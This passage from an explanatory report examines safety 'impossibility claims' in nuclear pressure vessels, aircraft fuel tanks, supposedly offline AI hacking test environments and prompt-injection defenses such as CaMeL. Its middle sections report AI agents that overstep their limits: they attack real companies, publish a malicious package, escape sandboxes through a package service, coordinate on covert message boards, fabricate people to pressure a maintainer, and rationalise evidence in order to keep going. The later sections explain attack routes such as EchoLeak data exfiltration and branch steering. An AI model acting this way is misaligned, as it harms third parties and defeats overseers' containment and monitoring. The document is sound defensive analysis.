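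Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, accepts such arguments reluctantly. Its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of Metal Structures, Systems and Components* (2020), states that ONR "does not seek or encourage" safety cases that dismiss the possibility of a component breaking completely. A plant's owner should make this argument only if the consequences of a break would be unacceptable, or if the owner cannot show that they would be acceptable. The owner may not use it to avoid working out the consequences, and must support it with more than an assertion that the component is very strong.

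The guide limits how much reliability anyone can plausibly claim. For a pressure vessel, inspectors should not believe a rate of complete failure much lower than one in 10 million to one in 100 million per year of operation. For a pipe weld, the limit is about ten times lower. The world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, so no operating record could confirm even the one in 10 million figure for a vessel. The ONR therefore treats such numbers as limits on what is credible. It relies mainly on engineering evidence and says that a safety case of this type cannot be a formal proof of the reliability it implies.

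The evidence has to show that the component is as free of defects as possible and that it would tolerate the defects it has. The second requirement is there in case the first turns out to be false. An engineer calculates the smallest crack that would break the vessel, then compares it with the largest crack that inspectors might miss, plus any growth during the vessel's life. Suppose a 20-millimeter crack would break the vessel, inspectors can reliably find anything over 8 millimeters, and a crack might grow by 2 millimeters. The crack that would break the vessel is then twice the size of the largest one likely to be present, which is the margin British practice usually aims for. To rely on the 8-millimeter figure, the owner has to test the inspectors and their equipment on samples with known flaws.

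The ONR lists 16 types of evidence, from proven materials and test results to monitoring during operation and a process for learning from other plants. An inspector checks that a shortcoming in any one of them could not by itself cause the component to fail, but the ONR does not expect each to be perfect. If the owner presents several independent lines of argument, the inspector must judge each separately and look for anything that could undermine more than one. A bad batch of steel, for example, could invalidate both a strength calculation and a test on a sample from another batch.

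Belgium had to rely on the second line of argument in 2012, when ultrasonic inspections found thousands of tiny flaws in the reactor vessels at Doel 3 and Tihange 2. Later, more sensitive inspections put the total at about 13,000 in one vessel and 3,000 in the other. The flaws had almost certainly been there since the steel was forged about three decades earlier, so the belief that the vessels were nearly free of defects had been wrong from the start. The inspections would have invalidated a safety case that relied only on that belief. In 2015, after further tests and calculations, the Belgian regulator concluded that the vessels could tolerate the flaws and let both reactors restart. Critics disputed the calculations. Neither vessel failed before the reactors closed, but a few more years of operation cannot prove the calculations right.

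The method suits steel better than software. Cracks usually grow slowly, and inspectors can look for them before they become dangerous. A software flaw gives no such warning, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it immediately. AI developers can more easily adopt the rule that no single shortcoming should be enough to cause the disaster.

### Aircraft fuel tanks after TWA 800

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The explosion began in the center fuel tank, which held little liquid fuel but contained a mixture of fuel vapor and air. Air-conditioning equipment directly below the tank had heated it while the aircraft waited on the ground, which helped make the mixture flammable.

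A fuel tank explosion needs fuel vapor, oxygen and a source of ignition. Designers had accepted that vapor and oxygen would often be present and had concentrated on excluding ignition sources. They limited the electrical energy that could enter a tank and protected the equipment inside it against sparks. This was an inbound impossibility claim, that nothing able to ignite the vapor could get into the tank.

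The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, never identified the ignition source with certainty. In its final report in 2000, it judged that a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent excessive voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. That wiring was safe at its normal voltage, but it ran alongside wires that carried much higher voltages. The NTSB concluded that relying solely on eliminating ignition sources was a fundamental mistake, because experience had shown that engineers could not predict and reliably exclude them all.

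Two other accidents added to the evidence from TWA 800. The center tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Manila in 1990, and the center tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok in March 2001. Investigators did not conclusively identify the ignition source in either case. If an aviation authority had required proof of the exact ignition path before acting, safety changes might have been delayed for a long time.

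The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to improve the original barrier by ordering manufacturers in 2001 to review their fuel systems for possible ignition sources. The reviews found many that earlier analyses had missed, and led to a long series of mandatory repairs and inspections. This work was worthwhile, but the number of discoveries suggested that other ignition sources might remain unfound.

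In 2008 the FAA also required many airliners to have less flammable vapor in their fuel tanks. The usual method is to pass air through hollow fibers that let oxygen escape more easily than nitrogen, then send the nitrogen-rich air into the tank. Air is about 21 percent oxygen, and at low altitude a tank with less than about 12 percent will not explode even if there is a spark. Airlines had until the end of 2017 to modify existing passenger aircraft with the most vulnerable tanks, but the FAA did not require them to modify existing cargo aircraft.

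The new nitrogen system reduces the risk from any spark, including sparks from sources nobody has listed. Suppose it cuts the share of time that the vapor in a heated tank is flammable from 20 percent to 3 percent. A spark at a random moment would then be about one-seventh as likely to cause an explosion. The benefit would be smaller if sparks were more common while the system was off, for example during electrical maintenance on the ground.

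For a new airliner with a tank inside the fuselage, the FAA allows the vapor to be flammable for at most 3 percent of operating time, averaged over the fleet. The manufacturer must count the time that aircraft fly with a broken nitrogen system. The rules against ignition sources still apply, so an explosion now requires a spark that the designers failed to prevent, at a moment when the vapor is flammable.

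## AI test environments said to have no internet access

Developers test how well an AI model can hack by asking it to break into a simulated target. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to find a secret piece of data on another machine. Developers often switch off the safeguards used in released models to learn how dangerous the model could be. During such a test, the model's supposed lack of internet access may be the main protection for real companies.

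In 2026, the claim that a test environment had no internet access proved false at Anthropic and twice at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody had noticed. In July, OpenAI's models had no connection of their own, but they found a service inside the company's network that did. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another model gained some access through a supporting network service. The simplest check, trying to load a web page from inside the environment, would have revealed Anthropic's problem but not OpenAI's in July.

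### An open connection at Anthropic's partner

Anthropic began checking its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. All three incidents involved test environments from an outside partner, Irregular.

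Each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing. This violated the first of the five conditions behind an impossibility claim, which is that the description matches the system as built. Industrial companies that wrongly believed their systems were air-gapped had made the same mistake.

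In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and broke into its systems. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection to the exercise. The intrusions relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and did not require the models' most advanced skills.

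The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task, and nobody had noticed for about seven months.

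Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, although Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake about an undiscovered incident.

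### Thousands of runs without an incident

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before July, a very large number of tests with no known incident would still have been poor evidence that Anthropic's environments were sealed.

Most runs without an incident are weak evidence that a test environment is offline, because an open connection probably would not have led to an incident anyway. A model that finds the flag where the designers put it has no reason to look elsewhere. If a model does reach the internet, the incident may still go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of July, Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organizations in the first set of incidents, and neither had detected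 the intrusion.

Suppose an open internet connection leads to a noticed incident in one run out of 10,000. A developer could then do 5,000 runs in an environment that was open the whole time and still have about a 60 percent chance of noticing nothing. A mistake in a shared configuration would also affect every run, so the runs don't count as 5,000 separate checks of the settings. Trying once to load a public web page from inside the environment would have taken seconds and given far better evidence.

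The figure of one in 23,500 does not measure the danger of an open connection, either. It is based on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained access, probably far more than the runs in which it had access and a reason to use it. A test in which the internet was deliberately left open gives a better idea of that danger.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let its agents go online to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had not claimed that they were cut off from the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

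In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs, so it acted outside its task in about one in five. That rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful intrusions, and errors in some of AISI's prompts made agents believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Even so, the difference is too large to treat Anthropic's rate as typical of a capable model with a hard task and an open connection.

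AISI had relied on a judgment about behavior. It had considered the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its one structural barrier was the virtual machines that separated the agents from its own systems. No agent tried to break out of these machines, so the incident provides almost no evidence about whether they would have stopped one.

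The unsanctioned behavior began on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic until July 28 because it was not designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### False statements in the prompt

Anthropic's models attacked real companies through an internet connection they had been told they didn't have, which makes it harder to determine why they did it. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were mainly operational failures. Claude had called the internet a simulation in its reasoning, and the company took this as a sign that Claude believed it was one.

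After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that its claim about what Claude believed had been too strong. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults in its models: they tend to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, and they are willing to risk harm to finish a task.

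Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. The misconfiguration therefore removed a barrier and gave the model a reason to think it had permission. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

This is a problem for a safety case that counts isolation and good behavior as two separate safeguards, because one mistake weakened both. Once the isolation had failed, only the model's behavior could prevent harm, and the prompt had given the model a false description of its situation.

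Anthropic now recommends writing boundaries into prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoiding claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false. Prompts should also specify which systems and actions are within the exercise. These changes take almost no effort and would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it is less clear that they would have stopped Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

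An instruction still depends on the model's behavior to work as a safeguard. In November 2026, the Australian government's cybersecurity guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warned organizations not to rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into a model.

### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's environment was better protected than the one Anthropic's partner had set up. When it first disclosed the July incident, OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment" with one exception: models could install software packages through a service hosted inside the company. A week later, it said the environment had not given the models "direct Internet access".

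OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but programs often need packages from public registries. To provide these without letting the agents contact the registries themselves, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that kept copies of packages and fetched new ones over its own internet connection when needed. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and made it send requests on their behalf.

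OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that staff had tested and validated the sandbox. They may well have tested it properly for the most obvious problem, direct access to the internet. On July 9, an agent that had already broken out of its container tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory. An engineer who tried to load a web page from inside would also have been blocked and might have concluded that the environment was sealed.

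A second isolation claim, that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate, also failed because of Artifactory. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install packages. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to use it to leave files for one another, which created a covert channel that was easy to read.

The dates come from OpenAI and from the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day.

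| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with a task it cannot complete offline tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around the same time, an internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights over Artifactory |
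| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation but advise that it need not stop |
| July 4 | Heavy use by agents knocks Artifactory offline |
| July 5–6 | Staff revoke credentials and block the routes they know about |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
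| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen forbidden internet access about six weeks before the agents regained it on July 8. OpenAI should have paused the evaluations that relied on isolation at that point, until it understood how the agents had got out. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, or why what the team had seen in May did. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation.

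### A repair that covered only known routes

On July 5 and 6, staff dealt with the problems they had found. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted what agents could ask it to do. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents were writing messages in folder names instead of files and had found another way to make Artifactory connect to the internet.

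After the repair, agents that were very good at finding software flaws could still send requests to a complicated program with an internet connection. Fixing one flaw left fewer routes to the internet, but gave little reason to believe that none remained.

The threat from the model inside the environment could also change. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the activity was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI could erase the messages, but the model may have kept what it learned from using them, and comparing the sandbox before and after a repair would not reveal this.

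The tasks gave agents a strong reason to keep looking for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, called ExploitGym, and some of these may have no known solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. The board also let agents share whatever they found. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a flaw, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and all 1,000 can then use it. A red team that studies one agent at a time would seriously underestimate the danger.

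METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, examined the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI's account partly agrees with this. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and worried that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. The grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the extra work.

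Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to July 13. Their analysis is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did after the restart, but it does not cover the sighting in May, the alert in June or the repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's own technical report for its account of the warnings the company missed.

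OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring. The estimate also suggests that the monitors might have prevented the attack but not the first unintended access to the internet.

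### A third failure in September

The stronger network controls that OpenAI announced in August did not end the problem. On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a supporting network service that was still reachable. The pause lasted until October 1.

This incident was smaller than July's, but in some ways it is stronger evidence against relying on isolation claims. In July, OpenAI could say that the agents had used flaws nobody knew about. By September, it had investigated a major escape, hired outside advisers and moved staff to security work, but its list of reachable services was still incomplete. Very few organizations will ever check an isolation claim as thoroughly as OpenAI had reason to check this one.

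The two OpenAI incidents also suggest that reviewers should examine the services that support a sandbox. Sandboxes need these services for tasks such as installing software, looking up addresses and storing results, and each service may be able to reach something that the sandbox cannot. A reviewer should ask for a list of everything the sandbox can contact, then a list of everything those services can contact. The second list is much longer, so the sandbox should be able to contact as few services as possible.

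### Offline training

OpenAI responded by removing the connection these services had been using. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored version of the web and attributes the decision to OpenAI's assessment of current security frameworks. The company does not think full isolation is possible yet.

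A stored copy is a structural improvement because a model can read a saved page but cannot send anything to the site that published it. The server that holds the copy may have flaws, as Artifactory did, but a model that takes over the server gains nothing beyond the copy unless the server has a network route out. A stored copy is also less realistic, because a saved page cannot respond to a login or show changes made after it was saved.

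Working offline also makes monitoring easier. If there should be no internet traffic, a monitor can raise an alarm at any connection, whereas if some traffic is legitimate, it has to distinguish a normal package download from an attack disguised as one. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that a separate mechanism can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

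A halting time of 35 seconds is short compared with the July attack, in which agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems. But the halting time is measured from when a person or program gives the order to halt. In July, 11 days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to act. A safety case that cites the halting time should also give evidence about the detection time, which is likely to be much longer and is harder to measure.

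OpenAI wrote in August that higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that month. Developers with less money or under more commercial pressure may be tempted to keep a convenient connection and call the environment isolated.

### Checks before each run

Anthropic's changes focus on finding mistakes in the setup. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It asked outside testers of its less restricted models to adopt practices that it also follows. Under these practices, a hacking evaluation should by default run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model being tested, and someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

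Before testing begins, the model itself should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. This should happen under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should stop and report if it gets out. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a broken or impossible task encourages a model to look for another way to finish. AISI added similar checks after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened its internet controls and introduced real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluations.

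Anthropic also built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This suggests that setup errors are more common than escapes. That may not hold for stronger models, which will find more of the flaws that only a skilled attacker can use.

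Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to do the checks, but not to drop the other safeguards, because before July Anthropic had believed that the environments were isolated.

### Escape tests by OpenAI's own models

OpenAI used its strongest models to run large-scale attacks on its new containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defenses and resumed frontier training.

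The models found flaws in each of three separate barriers, after the company had spent weeks improving its security. This is strong evidence against any claim that the improved environment was sealed at the start of the tests. If a model that has already found several real flaws then searches the repaired system at length and finds nothing, a reviewer has better reason for confidence in that system than if the model had no such record.

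That confidence depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model reports what it finds, but a misaligned model might conceal a route. Planting a few known flaws and checking whether the model reports them would help, though a model that recognized the planted flaws could report only those. The second is that the testing model is at least as capable as the models the environment will hold. If a developer tests an environment with today's best model, its successor might find routes that the older model missed. The successor would have to repeat the tests before anyone relied on the barrier to contain it, and the developer would need a stronger barrier around the one being tested during the successor's first attempt.

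## Inputs to a language model said to carry no instructions

A sandbox limits what a model can contact, but the model still has to read text that a stranger may have written. A developer may make the third form of impossibility claim, that this text is only data and cannot act as an instruction. The claim is false for a language model on its own. Researchers have built systems around models that make a narrower version of the claim true, but these systems complete fewer of users' tasks.

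### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and they matter only because the model was trained to treat the text after them differently. No component of the model enforces a rule against following instructions in text marked as a document.

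Suppose a user asks an assistant to save a soup recipe from a website in a folder called "Recipes". In a note on the site, the cook who runs it suggests filing the recipe under "Winter", and the assistant does so. A stranger's sentence has determined what the assistant did with the user's files, even though it did no harm and the user may even like the idea. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the same weakness by putting text in material that a model reads as data to change what the model does.

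Developers cannot simply train models to ignore every request in a document, because users often want the model to act on such requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The assistant reads the task list as data, but it also has to follow the entries as instructions.

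Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. A parameterized query prevents this because the website sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then never interprets the text as part of the command. Marking memory as non-executable gave processors a similar separation between code and data.

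In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns against comparing the two attacks. The post argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure, as SQL injection does. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can always find a way to make it misuse authority it was given by someone else. It advises developers to limit the system's actions with ordinary software, and to consider not using a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It also passes on the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

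### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read employees' email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known prompt injection to extract confidential data from an AI product in real use. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. Text in the email led Copilot to put a link to an outside image in its answer, with confidential information encoded in the image's address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

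The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. The classifier and the filter both relied on recognizing bad text, and each missed a variant. The browser rule was structural, but the approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites. OpenAI's package service had the same weakness.

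Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and knew of no use against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The stolen data was sent from the service's side, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. Researchers found both attacks, so the two cases are good evidence that the route works, but not of how often criminals use it.

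### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Many published defenses try to make the model, or a filter in front of it, better at resisting malicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defenses. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model misbehave. Developers had reported near-zero success for attackers against most of the defenses, but they had typically tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with generic automated methods.

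An adaptive attacker studies the defense and revises the attack until it works. The team automated this with a loop that generates candidate attacks, scores them and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. It also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

One of the defenses marked which text to trust, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

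The team assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, so its figures do not predict how often a malicious email would work in practice. Five members had also helped design CaMeL, a structural alternative, which gave them some stake in the outcome, although the team checked the successful attacks by hand. The results show that the same defense can score 1 percent on one test and 95 percent on another, so a low score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defense works.

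Newer models resist old attacks much better than earlier models did. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran a fixed set of attacks on models with no added defenses in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5, and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. The team warns that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered.

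### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), by Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described a different approach that uses two models and lets only one see untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025.

CaMeL has three parts. The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The reader is a second language model that processes untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the planner's program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before it calls a tool.

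Suppose Dana asks the assistant to find the notes from Tuesday's budget meeting and email a summary to Priya. The planner writes a program with four steps.

| Step | Who carries it out | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The file tool | The text is untrusted, and only people who attended the meeting may see it |
| Summarize them | The reader | The summary came from the notes, so the same restrictions apply |
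| Look up Priya's address | The contacts tool | The address came from Dana's own contacts, which the policy trusts |
| Send the summary to that address | The email tool | The policy allows this only if Priya may see the notes |

The planner finishes the program before the file tool opens the notes, and never receives their contents. Suppose an outsider has added a request to the notes to send the company's accounts to another address. The reader may treat the request as an instruction and produce a useless summary. But the reader cannot send anything, and the program has no step that opens the accounts or writes to the outsider, who can corrupt a value in the program but cannot add a step to it.

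The policy guards against a different mistake, disclosing the notes to someone who isn't allowed to see them. This would happen if Priya did not attend the meeting, even though the program is exactly what Dana asked for. In that case, the interpreter can block the email or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm it. A policy can also require the address to come from a trusted source. That would stop the email if Dana had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever the notes mention.

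CaMeL therefore relies on the claim that no instruction in the notes can change the program, rather than the claim that the notes carry no instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, after the older defense that keeps a program on its intended path. The property doesn't depend on how well the model reading the notes resists attack, so an adaptive attacker who can always fool that model still can't add a step to the program.

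### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, with attacks hidden in the material the tasks use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a task completion rate of 67 percent for CaMeL. A revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper reports 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

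*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a much worse result from running CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With another model, turning the checks on reduced completed runs from 34 to 18. CaMeL with its checks on blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but many did not finish. Banking is an especially hard test because paying a bill often requires an account number from a document that the policy treats as untrusted. Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but they also cite another group's test on Slack tasks, in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

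CaMeL defends against attacks both by planning in advance and by checking policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or file the task would never use. Planning in advance is generally enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 pairings really test the policy checks. A perfect score on the whole benchmark is therefore weaker evidence for the checks than it appears.

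Planning in advance failed unexpectedly on one task, which told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the tool it named. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, and did so in two runs. The planner built this weird machine without breaking CaMeL's rules or seeing the file's contents.

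Some of the loss in task success should shrink as models improve, because better planners can more reliably write a program without seeing the data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners still cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as paying a legitimate invoice whose account number the policy treats as untrusted.

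### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL does not guarantee that the data are true. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that pays an invoice on which an attacker has changed the account number. Every step of the plan is what the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that an email might also make the reader return an empty summary. A stricter policy could block every value from an untrusted document, but it would block correct values too.

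CaMeL also does not stop false data from affecting which of the planner's steps the agent takes. This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to decide in advance what to do in every situation it can foresee. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a branch but can trick the agent into taking one, which the team calls branch steering. For example, many plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement can get the agent to click on the advertisement.

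A policy can check the recipient of an email but little about a click, because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defense against branch steering in these agents will be probabilistic. Their system kept up to 57 percent of frontier models' performance. A later system, COBRA, instead checks the web requests and tool calls that the agent's actions produce. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists as an open problem how COBRA could check the meaning of free-form text in an otherwise valid request.

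Tallam and Miller identify further gaps in CaMeL. It trusts the user's request, even if someone has persuaded the user to paste in a malicious one. It does not check the answer shown to the user, so a summary might include an attacker's instruction that the user then follows. Information can also leak through timing, error messages or the number of times a loop runs. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and offer little evidence for their proposed remedies, but the gaps follow from CaMeL's design.

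Garby and colleagues found errors in the tracking. Suppose a program first assumes that a customer is rich, and changes this to "not rich" only if the secret account balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret only when the program changes it, so for a rich customer "rich" stays marked as public and the program may email it to anyone. CaMeL also did not track the software that restarts a failed program, which allowed a second leak. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can learn the rest bit by bit. CaMeL's designers had called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

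### Later information-flow systems

CaMeL is one of a family of information-flow systems, which label data and restrict where labeled data may go. Another is Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, which plans one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner and replaces each with a name, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the planner has to know whether an email contains a meeting request, it can have a separate model read the email and answer yes or no. The attacker may be able to change that answer, but a single bit can't contain a new instruction.

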